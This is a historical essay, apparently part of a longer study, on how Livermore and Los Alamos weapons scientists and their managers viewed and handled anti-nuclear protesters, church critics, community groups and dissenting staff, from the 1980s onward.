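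Loeb complained in MIT Technology Review that the book avoids moral judgment. He objected to its treatment of scientists and protesters as holding "competing regimes of truth," a phrase from the philosopher Michel Foucault. The idea goes back to Gusterson's dissertation, *Testing times*, which treats both activists and weapons scientists as products of their surroundings. Loeb thought the two sides shared some standards by which they could be judged, such as the duty to avoid causing pain. He conceded that the scientists would accept this standard and reply that deterrence prevents pain. The argument then depends on whether deterrence works, and an anthropologist can't settle that by finding out how people came to believe in it, because people can learn true beliefs from their colleagues as easily as false ones.

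Gusterson has been more willing to judge weapons scientists in public than Loeb's complaint suggests. He told Caldicott that they had a "stunted imagination" about politics because they assumed the international system of their day would last. He also objected to their confidence that Americans and Europeans could be trusted with nuclear weapons and other peoples could not. He ended his 2016 talk by showing a picture of a missile and asking the audience whether they shared the scientists' faith that it would always stay in its silo.

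## How Livermore scientists judged the demonstrators

The demonstrators at Livermore doubted that the missiles would never be launched, and the scientists who drove past them had to decide what to make of people who thought so badly of their work. Most of the scientists whose opinions are on record were senior. Jack Kahn and Michael May were associate directors of the laboratory, and Paul Brown helped write official studies for its weapons program. A few younger designers told Broad what they thought of critics in general, and Gusterson got to know many employees some years after the largest blockades. The scientists' private remarks as they drove in on the morning of 21 June 1982 were probably less polite than anything they told a reporter.

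### The same goal by another method

During that blockade, Kahn told The Christian Science Monitor that "the goals of the lab employees and the protesters are similar." He thought they disagreed only about how to get peace, and that the laboratory's way was to negotiate from strength. Kahn was a manager speaking while police were arresting more than a thousand people outside, so his conciliatory tone could have been public relations. Brown had no crowd to placate when he made the same point at a conference in Washington in January 1989. He believed that he and the people who questioned his ethics had the same goals and "different approaches to solving the problem."

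Seeing an opponent as someone who shares your goal is generous, but it also favors the person who holds that view. If both sides want the same thing, they disagree only about which method works, and weapons scientists thought they knew more about that than the demonstrators did. Brown, for example, wrote that when he heard people question his colleagues' motives, he felt compelled to talk to them and convince them that the work was important and ethical.

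Many demonstrators would have rejected the idea that a laboratory designing new bombs was also pursuing peace, only by different means, because they saw the bomb itself as the danger. Some wore T-shirts that June morning that read "Stop the Bomb Where It Starts."

May took the comparison further in *Demonstrations*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in December 1986. He wrote that thousands of people coming over the hill with banners toward uniformed guards looked like a film about a medieval war. He also saw a likeness to war in the training, the logistics, the excitement, the mixed feelings about opponents and the memory of having shared in something important. For many people on both sides, he wrote, the demonstrations were "the moral equivalent of war," a phrase from the philosopher William James, who wanted a peaceful substitute for the discipline and comradeship of soldiers.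 May added that the demonstrators and the government's nuclear policy were both "putting on a show of war to avoid a much worse war," lines that Brown quotes with approval.

May had a point in comparing the protesters' tactics to deterrence. Stallone describes how the organizers of the 1982 blockade created a role for "minglers," supporters who joined each line of blockaders to swell it and left the road before the police moved in. Daniel Ellsberg, whom police arrested that day, told The Christian Science Monitor that the action showed more and more Americans were willing to go to jail to get their message across. Such tactics display resolve to an opponent, which is also how deterrence is supposed to work. The analogy is weaker for the threat itself, though May conceded only that the stakes were different. A government deters by threatening to destroy its adversary, whereas the blockaders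 threatened to sit in the road and then went to jail themselves.

### Outvoted, uninformed or disloyal

Brown respected the demonstrators' aims but thought they spoke for very few people. By his count, police arrested over 1,200 of the 3,000 people at the 1982 demonstration, but by 1989 even a hundred people rarely gathered at the laboratory's front gate. He thought the real majority was the voters who had asked for a strong defense in national elections. Following Joseph Nye, he said the public wanted both peace and strength, and he placed the laboratories in this political center. He acknowledged that his argument was "more of a populist than an ethical justification."

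It is also a weak account of public opinion. The number of people willing to be arrested is a poor measure of how many agree with them. In November 1982, five months after the big blockade, Californians narrowly approved a ballot measure calling for a mutual freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Leonard Post, an Oakland lawyer who advised the blockaders, told The Christian Science Monitor that they had tried petitions, referendums and letters to Congress before they broke the law.

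Another way to discount a blockade is to argue that the protesters have chosen the wrong target, because Washington decides which weapons the country builds. Brown never quite says this, but he thought a priest who came close to saying it had put the matter into perspective. Bryan Hehir, a key architect of the American Catholic bishops' letter on nuclear weapons, spoke in February 1985 at a meeting that included Livermore scientists. He expected the laboratories to push new technology and had nothing against "people doing what they are designed to do." He wanted politicians to do their own job, which was to listen to the scientists and then decide on nontechnical grounds. By this reasoning, protesters should go after the politicians. But Hehir was also sure that the laboratories "drive the dynamics," and Brown himself says that part of their task is to tell the government what new weapons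 could achieve. Since the laboratories propose the weapons, they seem a reasonable place to protest against them.

The young physicists of O Group were more dismissive and thought their critics largely uninformed. They told Broad (1984) that lots of people worried about the bomb, but that they themselves intended to do something about it. Lawrence West could not understand why everybody in the world wasn't looking for ways to eliminate nuclear war. These men were talking about opponents of their space weapons, some of them eminent physicists, so their remarks don't directly show what they thought of the demonstrators at the gate. Presumably they would have considered a blockader without a physics degree even less informed. But the demonstrators had done more than worry, and some had spent part of the previous summer detained in the county's tents.

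Thomas Weaver, the head of the X-ray laser program, objected to what he called a "simplistic view" that all weapons work is evil and that the country should lay down its arms. He contrasted it with a willingness to take "prudent risks in order to maintain our freedom." His words resemble the familiar retort that protesters owe their freedom to the weapons they protest against, but Weaver did not aim them at demonstrators. The view he criticized was also easier to argue against than that of the Livermore Action Group, which protested at the laboratory and wanted all countries to disarm, including the Soviet Union.

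*Use common sense when dealing with protesters* (1996), a notice to laboratory employees, contains a more suspicious judgment. Bill Sprouse of the laboratory's Special Projects Office told staff to sit tight if anyone blocked the road the next day. He warned that when journalists are present, protesters sometimes want a confrontation to make employees look bad. He expected no trouble this time because the organizers had chosen Gandhi's birthday and promised nonviolence. The notice doesn't name the laboratory and may come from Los Alamos, so it is better evidence of how security staff thought than of opinion at Livermore.

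The oldest and harshest judgment came from the men and boys who picketed the peace vigil of 21 December 1961 and accused it of communist inspiration. Two more of their signs, as transcribed by the Oakland Museum of California, read "Americans are fighters not pacifists!" and "Remember Pearl Harbor, Americans be prepared." Besides accusing the pacifists, the second implies that weakness invites attack, a position Kahn expressed more diplomatically. Nobody has established that these men worked at the laboratory. The photographer's envelope identifies them only as "opponents" of the pacifists. They may well have been townspeople with the day off, since 21 December was a Thursday and they had brought boys along.

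The belief in a shared goal seems to have been common among Livermore's managers, since Kahn, May and Brown each expressed a form of it over six and a half years. Several members of O Group considered critics uninformed, but O Group was an unusual team of about fifty. None of the scientists who spoke in the 1980s called the demonstrators disloyal. By then some of the laboratory's staff had marched for civil rights or against the Vietnam War, so they were unlikely to consider marching disloyal.

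### Two ways of handling fear

Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* offers the most ambitious explanation of the divide between the scientists and the protesters. He compared the two groups and concluded that they were alike in surprising ways. According to the book's publisher, the University of California Press, he thought both cultures reflected the hopes and anxieties of "an increasingly threatened middle class."

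The people who talked to reporters fit this description. The Christian Science Monitor found a lawyer and a bookstore owner among the blockade's organizers and advisers. The bookstore owner, Barbara Levy, said that even her stockbroker hoped to get arrested with her someday. The scientists inside were equally educated, and their careers depended on federal budgets. One obvious difference between the groups was sex. Post said that women usually led the new protest groups. The only women in O Group were secretaries, and Gusterson told Caldicott that women made up perhaps 6 or 7 percent of weapons designers in the 1980s, slightly more than their share of new physics doctorates. Gusterson linked the rise of the anti-nuclear movement to changing gender roles and to the shift away from an industrial economy.

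But if designers and demonstrators came from the same anxious middle class, their background can't explain why some of them built bombs and others sat in the road. Gusterson's stronger idea is about what each group learned to do with fear.

According to MIT Technology Review's summary of Gusterson's argument, weapons scientists had to repress a gut feeling of vulnerability that their opponents had to embrace. The scientists learned to trust the machines through years of successful tests. They also learned to think about victims in technical terms, and came to see a human body as a set of components struck by what Gusterson calls "blast waves and glass fragments." One scientist described the laboratory's business as "no stranger than making vacuum cleaners."

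Activists, by contrast, had to learn to fear nuclear war. Their campaign depended on that fear, but a war that has never happened is hard to feel afraid of in everyday life. Physicians such as Caldicott became important to the movement because they could describe in credible detail what a typical bomb would do to human beings. They could set their medical expertise against that of the strategists, whose vocabulary left out the human body.

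The comparison is Gusterson's, and he applied it to both groups, so it doesn't support a judgment that the demonstrators were ruled by fear. Calling someone frightened also doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Paul Loeb's objection to the book applies here too, because the activists he had interviewed feared less for themselves than for the world they would leave behind.

Levy's story supports Loeb. She had opposed the bomb since college in the 1950s but had felt powerless, and she became involved after police arrested her daughter at a nuclear power plant in 1977. She doesn't describe feeling terror. Gusterson himself, though, feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war, according to MIT News. His experience as an activist may have led him to see fear as more central to the movement than it was. The half of his comparison about scientists is better supported because he lived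 among them for two years.

### How each side confirmed the other's picture

If Gusterson is broadly right, the laboratory gate was one of the worst places for the two groups to meet. Demonstrators went there to make the danger vivid with songs, prayers and arrests. To a physicist who had learned to keep emotion out of technical judgments, they seemed to have feelings about nuclear weapons but little knowledge of them. He would respond by calmly explaining deterrence. An activist who had read Lifton on psychic numbing would see his calm as a symptom of it. His patient explanations would make him seem more numb to her, and her urgent descriptions of burned children would strengthen his impression that she didn't understand strategy.

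Brown's paper shows how this felt to someone inside the laboratory. He was most concerned about an assumption he thought many demonstrators made about scientists' motives. He quoted Nye's complaint about "the disease of nuclearism" and Nye's warning that moral reasoning requires some humility and charity. Brown was asking for a fair hearing, and he had a good case. Yet May's article, which Brown admired, also explained political conduct by its psychological rewards, such as excitement and comradeship, though May found those rewards on both sides.

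Precautions at the gate had a similar effect. Organizers expected rough handling, so they trained their members for arrest. The laboratory called in outside police because it expected thousands of trained lawbreakers. According to Stallone, some officers wore riot gear and used wrist locks on people who were not resisting. The police presence could easily make the laboratory look like a fortress to demonstrators, and it could also convince employees that the laboratory needed that protection.

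Brown called the demonstrations a good thing because they made him and his colleagues think harder about ethics, though he reported that this had reinforced their convictions. Ten years after the 1982 blockade, a participant recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can the Scientists of War Turn to Peace?* that the jailed demonstrators had spent their days happily imagining what the laboratory's scientists could do for unmet human needs. Few of their ideas "penetrated the front gate." The laboratories began looking for civilian missions in the early 1990s because the superpowers were cutting their arsenals and the old work was disappearing.

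### Critics who were not strangers

The scientists' usual reasons for discounting demonstrators did not apply to every critic. Nobody could call Ellsberg uninformed, since he had advised President Kennedy on nuclear weapons. The opponents of O Group's space weapons included people who had worked on the first atomic bombs and who by 1984 wanted a complete ban on building and testing nuclear weapons. Lowell Wood, the group's leader, treated criticism from such people as technical help. He told Broad that apt criticism helped refine ideas, and he had a quick answer to each objection. This was more respectful than calling the critics ignorant, but it dealt only with whether the weapons would work and did not address the objection that the country shouldn't build them at all.

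Gusterson told Caldicott in 2008 that people across the rest of the political spectrum had long dismissed the abolition of nuclear weapons as naive, until a group of powerful conservatives, including the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, took it up. Weapons scientists generally held that nuclear weapons could not be uninvented, but they could not attribute Kissinger's hope for abolition to innocence, as they could a demonstrator's.

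Other critics lived nearby. Marylia Kelley helped to found Tri-Valley CAREs in 1983, the year of the second mass blockade, to watch over the laboratory and campaign for the abolition of nuclear weapons. She said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2019) that even people who do not share her agenda think the organization plays a vital role. If so, part of the reason may be that a laboratory family could disagree with her about deterrence and still want somebody to ask what was in the local soil and water. Kelley was still organizing the Hiroshima gathering at the laboratory gate in 2019, long after the demonstrators from Berkeley had been released from jail and gone home.

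The best-documented conversation between the two sides is Gusterson's high-school debate with the designer Thomas Ramos in about 1984. The debate gave each man time to finish an argument without worrying about being late for work or going to jail. Gusterson discovered that Ramos "believed passionately" in the value of his work, which did not fit activists' expectation that weapons scientists were numbed technicians. The encounter is well known because it led to a book, so it is hardly typical. It shows that a weapons scientist could change an activist's view of weapons scientists in an afternoon, though Gusterson did not adopt Ramos's view of the weapons.

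Gusterson's reception at Livermore is also evidence of the scientists' attitude. He had expected a hard time, as a foreign citizen asking questions about a top secret laboratory, and he told Caldicott he was a little startled when people accepted him. They let him share their houses and play on their teams. Whatever they thought of demonstrators as a group, many were willing to spend their free time with a man who came from the peace movement and wanted to listen.

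### The churches turn critical

The scientists found it hardest to dismiss critics who shared their religion. Most of the people Gusterson interviewed were active Christians, and MIT News reports that some of them "suffered greatly" when churches turned against the laboratory in the 1980s. A believer could tell himself that a protester he didn't know misunderstood deterrence, but it was much harder to decide that his own church was wrong about morality.

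Yee notes that the churches in the town differed from their national organizations. Catholics could encounter both attitudes, because they went to Mass in a parish full of laboratory families but belonged to the diocese of Oakland and to a national church whose bishops had taken up the subject of nuclear war. A Catholic at the laboratory might hear no reproach from fellow parishioners and still know that his church had doubts about his job.

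The American bishops set out those doubts in a 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*. Brown describes their position on deterrence as a "conditional, interim acceptance." A speaker at a later Catholic meeting, reported in the Kroc Institute's *Bishops, Universities Commit to Revitalizing Catholic Engagement on Nuclear Disarmament*, explained that nuclear weapons were tolerable only for deterrence, and even then only as a step toward progressive disarmament. The bishops also offered the Church's support to Catholics who left the defense industry on grounds of conscience, and guidance to those who stayed and continued to examine their work.

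A Catholic weapons scientist could find both comfort and worry in this letter. The bishops permitted deterrence, which seemed to permit his job too, but only while the world was moving toward something better. A designer who spent the 1980s modernizing warheads might wonder whether it was. Brown's "dynamic deterrence" was one answer, since it combined constant modernization with negotiated reductions, but it would meet the bishops' condition only if the reductions came. In 1988 the bishops reviewed the progress since their first letter.

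Some Christians answered the criticism privately, believing that nobody would ever use the weapons or, like West, who had grown up an Episcopalian, that theirs would save lives. A few Catholics instead approached the Bishop of Oakland, John Cummins. They pointed out that his diocese contained two weapons laboratories (Livermore and a branch of Sandia), a large university and a major theological seminary, and persuaded him that people at these institutions should be talking to each other. This led to the meetings that Brown cited as proof of debate at the laboratory. Cummins paid for the first ones, and a University of California institute later took over the funding.

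The meetings began in about 1985 and were very different from a blockade. The organizers kept the press out so that people would speak openly and not grandstand. Speakers included defense researchers, political scientists, philosophers, pacifists and people from the churches. They discussed nuclear testing, alternatives to deterrence, and whether the bishops' letter had gone too far, done too little or been about right. Brown recalls that everyone was suspicious of everyone else's motives at first and that they often talked past one another. He found the small planning meetings especially good for building trust. By the seventh meeting, people were getting direct answers to hard questions, and May welcomed them by saying that they had all come "to worry about nuclear weapons together."

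Scientists also heard views from religious figures that demonstrators were unlikely to express. Someone at a Stanford lecture asked Hehir whether people who worked on weapons should be persuaded to switch to arms control. Brown reports that Hehir said the country needed excellent people in both fields, including some working on improvements that would make the strategic balance more stable. Coming from a priest who had helped shape the bishops' letter, this was close to an endorsement of Brown's kind of work. Brown naturally chose to repeat it, and a pacifist at the same meetings would have given him a different answer.

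Brown helped plan the meetings and was proud of them, so his description is probably flattering. Even so, he claims only that the participants came to appreciate one another's concerns, and he names nobody on either side who changed their mind about the weapons. He wished policymakers would sit through such a discussion, though he admitted it might make very little difference to them.

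## How the laboratories dealt with critics outside and on the staff

The people who came to the Catholic meetings had agreed in advance to listen to one another. Other critics had to reach employees in the ways the laboratory allowed. Around 1980, Livermore let the UC Nuclear Weapons Labs Conversion Project hand out leaflets near two of the cafeterias but not leave them in the visitors' center. The laboratory cooperated when the Project held a rally on university land next door, but managers refused when a Project member who worked at the laboratory asked to use an auditorium. The Project took the refusals to court, and the California Court of Appeal's *U. C. Nuclear Weapons Labs Conversion Project v. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory* (1984) describes these events.

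### Security at the gate

The Livermore laboratory had the police clear the road, so blockaders could make their point to the cameras but had little chance to speak to employees. The Department of Energy was stricter at the Nevada Test Site. Demonstrators there had to apply for a permit thirty days ahead, submit all leaflets for approval and stay in an area a mile from the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1986). A federal appeals court upheld these rules as neutral between viewpoints. Livermore was on the edge of a town and some of its neighbors were critics, so it could hardly have kept everyone a mile away.

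Livermore's security staff tolerated protesters but were suspicious of them. For a week in the spring of 1979, two Japanese Buddhists fasted and prayed at the visitors' center from sunrise to sunset, beating drums in front of pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nobody removed them. But members of the Conversion Project told Science for the People that the head of security approached one member in the cafeteria and accused the Buddhists of using mirrors to blow out a surveillance camera. He added that he could replace the tube in fifteen seconds. Someone also anonymously mailed the Project a laboratory intelligence report on the "anti-nuclear community" entitled "Information Bulletin # 1." Both stories come from the activists, though the mailed report suggests that somebody inside the laboratory was willing to leak to them.

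### The visitors' center

The visitors' center was open to almost anyone. *Earth Day at Livermore is Like Brotherhood Week at Auschwitz* (Aron, 1981) describes a visit to the center and an Earth Day exhibit beside it. The exhibit had wind-driven devices, small animals in cages and pictures of trees damaged by smog. It did not mention war or plutonium, although a plutonium leak had come to light a week earlier. Biomedical and environmental research dominated the exhibit but received 5 percent of the laboratory's budget. In the center's film, the round crater left by a nuclear test faded into the round Jefferson Memorial.

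When Aron asked a chemist at one of the tables about plutonium, the chemist said it was "just an alpha emitter" and that a piece of paper would stop it. Paper does stop the radiation from plutonium outside the body, but a speck of plutonium in the lungs can cause cancer.

Aron, a psychologist, concluded that the laboratory's scientists had built "a pretend world." Her article's title makes its bias plain, but the laboratory did not claim in court that the center was balanced. Its lawyers argued that the government had a right to choose its own message in a building it had set aside for that purpose.

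In February 1979 the Conversion Project asked to put literature in the center and to show slides there from time to time. The laboratory offered it the parking area instead. That October the laboratory refused the request to use the auditorium, which stood inside the fence. The Project sued in April 1980 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and in June a judge issued a preliminary injunction. The laboratory had to make room for the Project's literature and two large posters and let it show slides or a film twice a month. It also had to stop requiring outside groups to find an employee to sponsor their use of the auditorium.

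The laboratory appealed and lost in 1984. The judges placed the visitors' center somewhere between a public street, where anyone may speak, and a prison, so they asked whether the proposed speech was basically incompatible with the building's normal use. They reasoned that if the center existed to inform the public about the laboratory's work, a leaflet criticizing that work would not interfere. It would interfere only if the center existed to persuade people that the government was right, and the majority would not accept that purpose as a reason to keep critics out.

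Justice Scott dissented on this point, writing that the majority's logic would require the information centers at Yosemite and Muir Woods to make room for people who opposed public ownership of land. The laboratory had never let any outside group display literature in the center, so it had not singled out the Project, and Scott thought the parking lot was a reasonable alternative. The objection has some force, since most government exhibits present the government's view, though few of them concern anything as disputed as nuclear weapons.

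All three judges rejected the sponsor rule. The laboratory argued that the rule was neutral because it applied to every outside group, and that it raised morale and kept the room free for scientific meetings. But employees could decline to sponsor a group because they disliked its politics, and managers had no written standards for approving or refusing employees' requests. The majority also thought that even a sympathetic employee would probably not feel free to ask an employer to host its critics.

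The rule did allow some criticism. After the Project sued, managers granted the request they had earlier turned down. In 1980 the economist Seymour Melman and Rear Admiral Gene LaRocque, of the Center for Defense Information, spoke about the arms race one evening in the laboratory's auditorium. Project members could hardly believe it. In 1981 they told Science for the People that they still needed an employee to request the room, a year after the judge had ordered the laboratory to drop that condition. The order was presumably on hold during the appeal.

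The ruling did more to help critics reach the public than the staff, who had little reason to visit an exhibition about their own workplace. The judges suggested that the Project might have no right to use the laboratory's internal communications or print its own views in laboratory publications.

Seventeen years later, local critics used the ruling to address employees directly. Tri-Valley CAREs' *New Exhibits At Livermore Lab*, an announcement from December 2001, describes two wall panels that three groups were about to install in the center. One showed a skull and part of the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser used in weapons research, with a message for current and prospective staff: "Your mind is a terrible thing to waste." The other had the same message about their health.

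### Advisers inside the laboratory

Marylia Kelley, who helped found Tri-Valley CAREs, moved to Livermore in 1976 to study journalism at Berkeley. She saw the town as an adorable small community with lots of parks, and only slowly understood what its main employer did. Her co-founders in 1983 included a computer scientist from Sandia, a human resources specialist and a retiree from the Livermore laboratory. A laboratory employee who went to a meeting would therefore find neighbors and colleagues there.

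According to Kelley's interview with Physics Today, the group has always had scientists as members, and others at the laboratory became informal advisers. They explained the science without classified information and sometimes suggested questions for the group to ask. Kelley says that the group tries to investigate the technical questions before it decides whether to support or oppose a project, so it could use their advice. One employee brought unclassified pictures of nuclear tests to a meeting. He was not convinced that the world should get rid of nuclear weapons, but he was sure that someone outside the laboratory should be watching it.

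Kelley is the only source for these advisers, and she has an interest in showing that insiders respect her organization. But her account is believable because she claims so little; she doesn't say that the advisers had turned against weapons work.

### The incinerator

The group's clearest local success concerned waste. In June 1988 the Department of Energy's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement, Decontamination and Waste Treatment Facility* (1988) proposed a new plant at Livermore for hazardous and radioactive waste, including an incinerator whose stack would have emitted small amounts of radioactivity. This gave opponents something to fight in their own town. On 6 August 1989, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, protesters built a huge mock incinerator at a rally in a Livermore park. The Oakland Museum of California has a photograph of it.

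The laboratory's director, John Nuckolls, proposed canceling the incinerator, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. This left the laboratory without an approved long-term plan for waste that was both toxic and radioactive. Kelley says laboratory officials credited her group with stopping the project. Tri-Valley CAREs (2023) also claims to have permanently shut down the laboratory's existing incinerator.

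The group had help with the second of these from the federal Environmental Protection Agency, which proposed in October 1989 to deny the existing incinerator a permit (EPA, 1989). Residents could press for such a decision, but only a regulator could make it. The victory was also limited, since it didn't stop any weapons work and Nuckolls wanted to go ahead with the rest of the waste plant. Ten years later the state allowed the laboratory to build a large new treatment complex. Kelley (1999), in *Lab to Build Nuclear Waste Complex Without Environmental Review*, complains that the state's regulators rebuffed her group's objections.

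### Why contamination was easier to discuss

A weapons scientist could oppose the incinerator without concluding that his career was a mistake. He and his children breathed the same air as Kelley. The dispute also concerned quantities that people could measure and compare with a legal limit, which they cannot do with deterrence.

The law also gave critics of contamination a formal role. The main Livermore site and Site 300, where the laboratory tests explosives, are both on the Superfund list, the federal program for cleaning up the country's most polluted places. Superfund requires public participation, and Tri-Valley CAREs has used that requirement at Site 300 since the site was listed in 1990. By 1995 the laboratory was sending cleanup documents to the group as well as to state and federal regulators, according to the laboratory's environmental report for that year. Opponents of the warheads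 themselves had no comparable role in the process.

*Barriers to Communication and Cooperation in Addressing Community Impacts of Radioactive Releases* (Harrach and Peterson, 1999), written by two Livermore employees, compares two discussions of radioactive releases, one more successful than the other. The more successful one concerned plutonium from Livermore in the soil of Big Trees Park, half a mile from the laboratory. The laboratory published more than a hundred pages of replies to comments, and a local newspaper quoted regulators, scientists and activists in support of the laboratory's plan for sampling the soil. In Berkeley, where a civilian laboratory was releasing small amounts of radioactive tritium, two years of monthly meetings achieved very little. The participants never agreed on how to spend $100,000 set aside for sampling, and four members of the panel resigned, calling it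 "a total sham."

Both estimated doses were far below the federal limit, so they don't explain the difference. One calculation for Livermore, which assumed a child regularly played in the park and ate some of the dirt, came to 0.4 percent of the permitted dose. Harrach and Peterson mostly blamed the Berkeley activists, whom they found aggressive and unwilling to compromise, and praised an unnamed activist leader in Livermore as skilled and effective. They described themselves as basically spectators, but they worked for a laboratory that had its own contamination to explain and were unlikely to fault the scientists.

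They wrote that stalemate is practically guaranteed if activists arrive believing that no dose is safe and that the facility must close. The Berkeley case therefore shows that disputes over contamination are not always easy to settle. Agreement was possible in Livermore because people could clean up a park without changing the laboratory's purpose. Abolishing nuclear weapons would have ended much of the laboratory's work, so Livermore activists who asked for abolition, however courteously, were making the kind of demand that had stalled the talks in Berkeley.

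Tri-Valley CAREs never gave up that demand but has had less success with it. Kelley thinks the group was a large part of the reason the United States did not develop a nuclear bomb for destroying underground targets in the early 2000s, but Congress made that decision. In 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons complex, approved expanded plutonium work at Livermore in its *Amended Record of Decision for the Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement*. Tri-Valley CAREs' *Reading Room* includes the group's demand that the government retract the decision.

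### Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder

Hugh DeWitt, a longtime critic on Livermore's staff, argued in the August 1983 issue of Physics Today for a treaty to end all nuclear testing (DeWitt 1983). He warned readers that after 26 years on the staff he had reached "some possibly heretical conclusions for a weapons-lab employee." The magazine printed an opposing article beside his.

Critics argued that a test ban was feasible and vital to the world's security, and that the laboratories bore a heavy responsibility for the arms race. The laboratories maintained that they only carried out national policy and gave policymakers the scientific truth. DeWitt, one of the critics, answered with examples of lobbying. In 1978, when President Carter was close to a test ban treaty, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore met him and argued against it. "We influenced Carter with facts," said Harold Agnew, the Los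 Alamos director, who believed they had changed the president's mind.

Weapons scientists themselves disagreed about whether the existing weapons needed testing. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, held that the deterrent would not stay credible for long without it. But Norris Bradbury, who had directed Los Alamos for 25 years, and two colleagues wrote to Carter that inspection and repair could keep the weapons reliable. DeWitt suspected that the laboratories had designed such delicate weapons because they had never seriously expected testing to stop. Experience during the test moratorium has since favored Bradbury's view, although the laboratories have had simulations and experimental machines that nobody had in 1978.

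Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who had worked extensively on weapons design, tried to settle through official channels whether the stockpile needed testing. In February 1982 he asked the university's scientific advisory committee for the two laboratories to study the question. In July he wrote to the university's president, David Saxon, that policymakers needed the answer. After some months of prodding, Kidder learned that the committee would not be allowed to do the study. DeWitt concluded that the question was too close to national policy for the university to address.

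Kidder knew the weapons and took a technical question to the committee that advised the university on science. The refusal suggests that expertise and use of the proper channel were not enough when the answer might weaken the case for testing.

Both men had already given affidavits supporting the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979, when the government obtained a court order to stop it from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb worked. The government eventually dropped the case. *Hugh Edgar DeWitt* (Gould 2014), an obituary signed by several fellow physicists, reports that DeWitt "paid a heavy price at Livermore" for his affidavit and other public stands.

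Gould doesn't say what penalty DeWitt faced. Livermore didn't dismiss him; he worked there for more than 39 years, retired in 1996 and stayed on as a visiting scientist. DeWitt wrote in 1989 that people without hawkish views never rose high at the laboratory, so it is reasonable to guess that he lost promotions. Neither DeWitt's article nor the obituary mentions any penalty for Kidder.

### A warning in the hall

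Kelley told Physics Today that she knew a scientist whose wife belonged to Tri-Valley CAREs. When the laboratory found out, his boss took him into the hall and told him he would never advance. He left for the University of Michigan. Kelley called the social control at the laboratory "extreme."

Lynda Seaver, a spokesperson for the laboratory, replied that it was unaware of such incidents and that employees were free to express their personal views. Her reply and the story could both be true, since a remark in a hall leaves no record and a boss who made it would be unlikely to report it. But Kelley's account is secondhand and gives neither a name nor a date. If it is accurate, the scientist was penalized for something his wife did in her own time, and he could hardly have appealed.

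### James Doyle

James Doyle's case is much better documented. He was a political scientist who had worked on nonproliferation at Los Alamos for 17 years. In February 2013 the journal Survival published his article "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons," which called deterrence a myth and credited luck with preventing nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. Doyle had written it in his spare time. The laboratory's rules did not require a security review, but he submitted the article for one, and the reviewers cleared it.

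The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, reported what followed. Within days of publication, a scientist in the weapons directorate and a staff member of the House Armed Services Committee suggested that the article contained secrets. Three trained reviewers again found none. The laboratory's chief classification officer, Daniel Gerth, overruled them and declared the article classified, although it was already on the journal's website and nobody asked the journal to withdraw it. Security staff ordered Doyle to bring in his home computer so that they could erase his drafts. He refused at first, then gave in when officials told him he would lose a day's pay for each day he refused. The laboratory suspended his security clearance for a month and later withdrew his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programs. In July 2014 it dismissed him.

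Los Alamos told Doyle that he was part of a program of layoffs, which Physics Today's *Investigation launched to review Los Alamos scientist's firing* (2014) attributes to budgetary reasons. Scott Gibbs, a senior manager who had disagreed with the article, said the complaints he heard were about secrecy, and he called the withdrawal of access part of a routine review. An internal inquiry found that both Doyle and the people who thought the article contained secrets had acted in good faith, and that nobody had infringed Doyle's intellectual freedom. It also called the laboratory's confusing rules on private writing "an unacceptable situation." Classification offices at the Energy and State departments upheld Gerth's decision.

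Doyle believed that the dismissal was retaliation, and some of the evidence supports him. He recalled a manager telling him, after an earlier article, that the laboratory would now review such writing for "message and political content." Another manager had asked him to balance the new article with arguments in favor of nuclear weapons. Los Alamos was seeking money from Congress at the time for a $6.5 billion plutonium factory. Doyle learned of his dismissal a day after reporters asked the government about his case. But 17 months had passed since the article appeared, and his former supervisor, Richard Wallace, who respected him, said that funding for his kind of expertise had been hard to find for years.

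The laboratory's explanation may be true but incomplete, because even a genuine layoff can give managers a chance to choose who leaves. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration asked the Energy Department's inspector general to investigate whether Doyle's views had played any part in his layoff. A letter published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation urged the inspector general to consider whether the department was using secrecy rules to stifle dissent. Senator Edward Markey pressed for a quick conclusion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sen. Markey to DoE*.

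### Which dissent the laboratories tolerated

DeWitt criticized his laboratory for decades and retired from it, whereas Doyle lost his job less than 18 months after his article appeared. DeWitt had an international reputation in plasma physics, and his research did not depend on whether managers liked his politics. Doyle researched policy, so his opinions were hard to separate from the work he needed managers to fund. The two men also had different kinds of employer, since the University of California alone ran Livermore when DeWitt wrote and a company managed Los Alamos in Doyle's time. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

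How critics fared also depended on what they criticized, though technical criticism was not always safe. Livermore's analysts could find fault with every basing scheme for the MX missile. But according to Hardman, Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons programs, ended up in a menial job after trying to correct Edward Teller's claims for the X-ray laser. Woodruff, Kidder and Doyle held very different views about nuclear weapons, but each said something that could have made the laboratory lose a program it wanted. The incinerator's opponents and the employees who explained unclassified science to Kelley's group did not threaten any weapons program. These cases probably exaggerate the danger of speaking out, since reporters would have had little to write about if an employee criticized a program and suffered nothing.

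The University of California Academic Senate asked a special committee to assess independently what opportunities laboratory staff had for free expression. At Los Alamos, the inquiry into Doyle's case recommended telling employees clearly that they must submit for review any writing related to their work, even if they wrote it as private citizens. Critics on the staff would then have to show such writing to the laboratory before anyone else could read it.

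Doyle's colleagues seem to have minded his article less than his managers did. One employee, who was not authorized to speak to reporters and asked not to be named, told the Center for Public Integrity that the article was well argued, that a scientist could respect it, and that Los Alamos should not be political.

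## Protest and memory in Los Alamos

The army built modern Los Alamos to make the atomic bomb, whereas Livermore was a town before it had a laboratory. *Los Alamos And The Beginning Of Our Nuclear Age*, an extract from Sarah Scoles's book *Countdown* (2024), describes a place on four mesas that still feels like a company town. The laboratory is the largest employer. The county's logo has an atom inside the "o" of "Los," and a replica of the wartime guard shack is now a public bathroom.

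About 18,000 people lived in Los Alamos in 1995. The laboratory's organized critics were mostly in Santa Fe, about 35 miles away, where the counterculture was strong. People who came from Santa Fe to protest against the bomb were also criticizing the reason the town existed.

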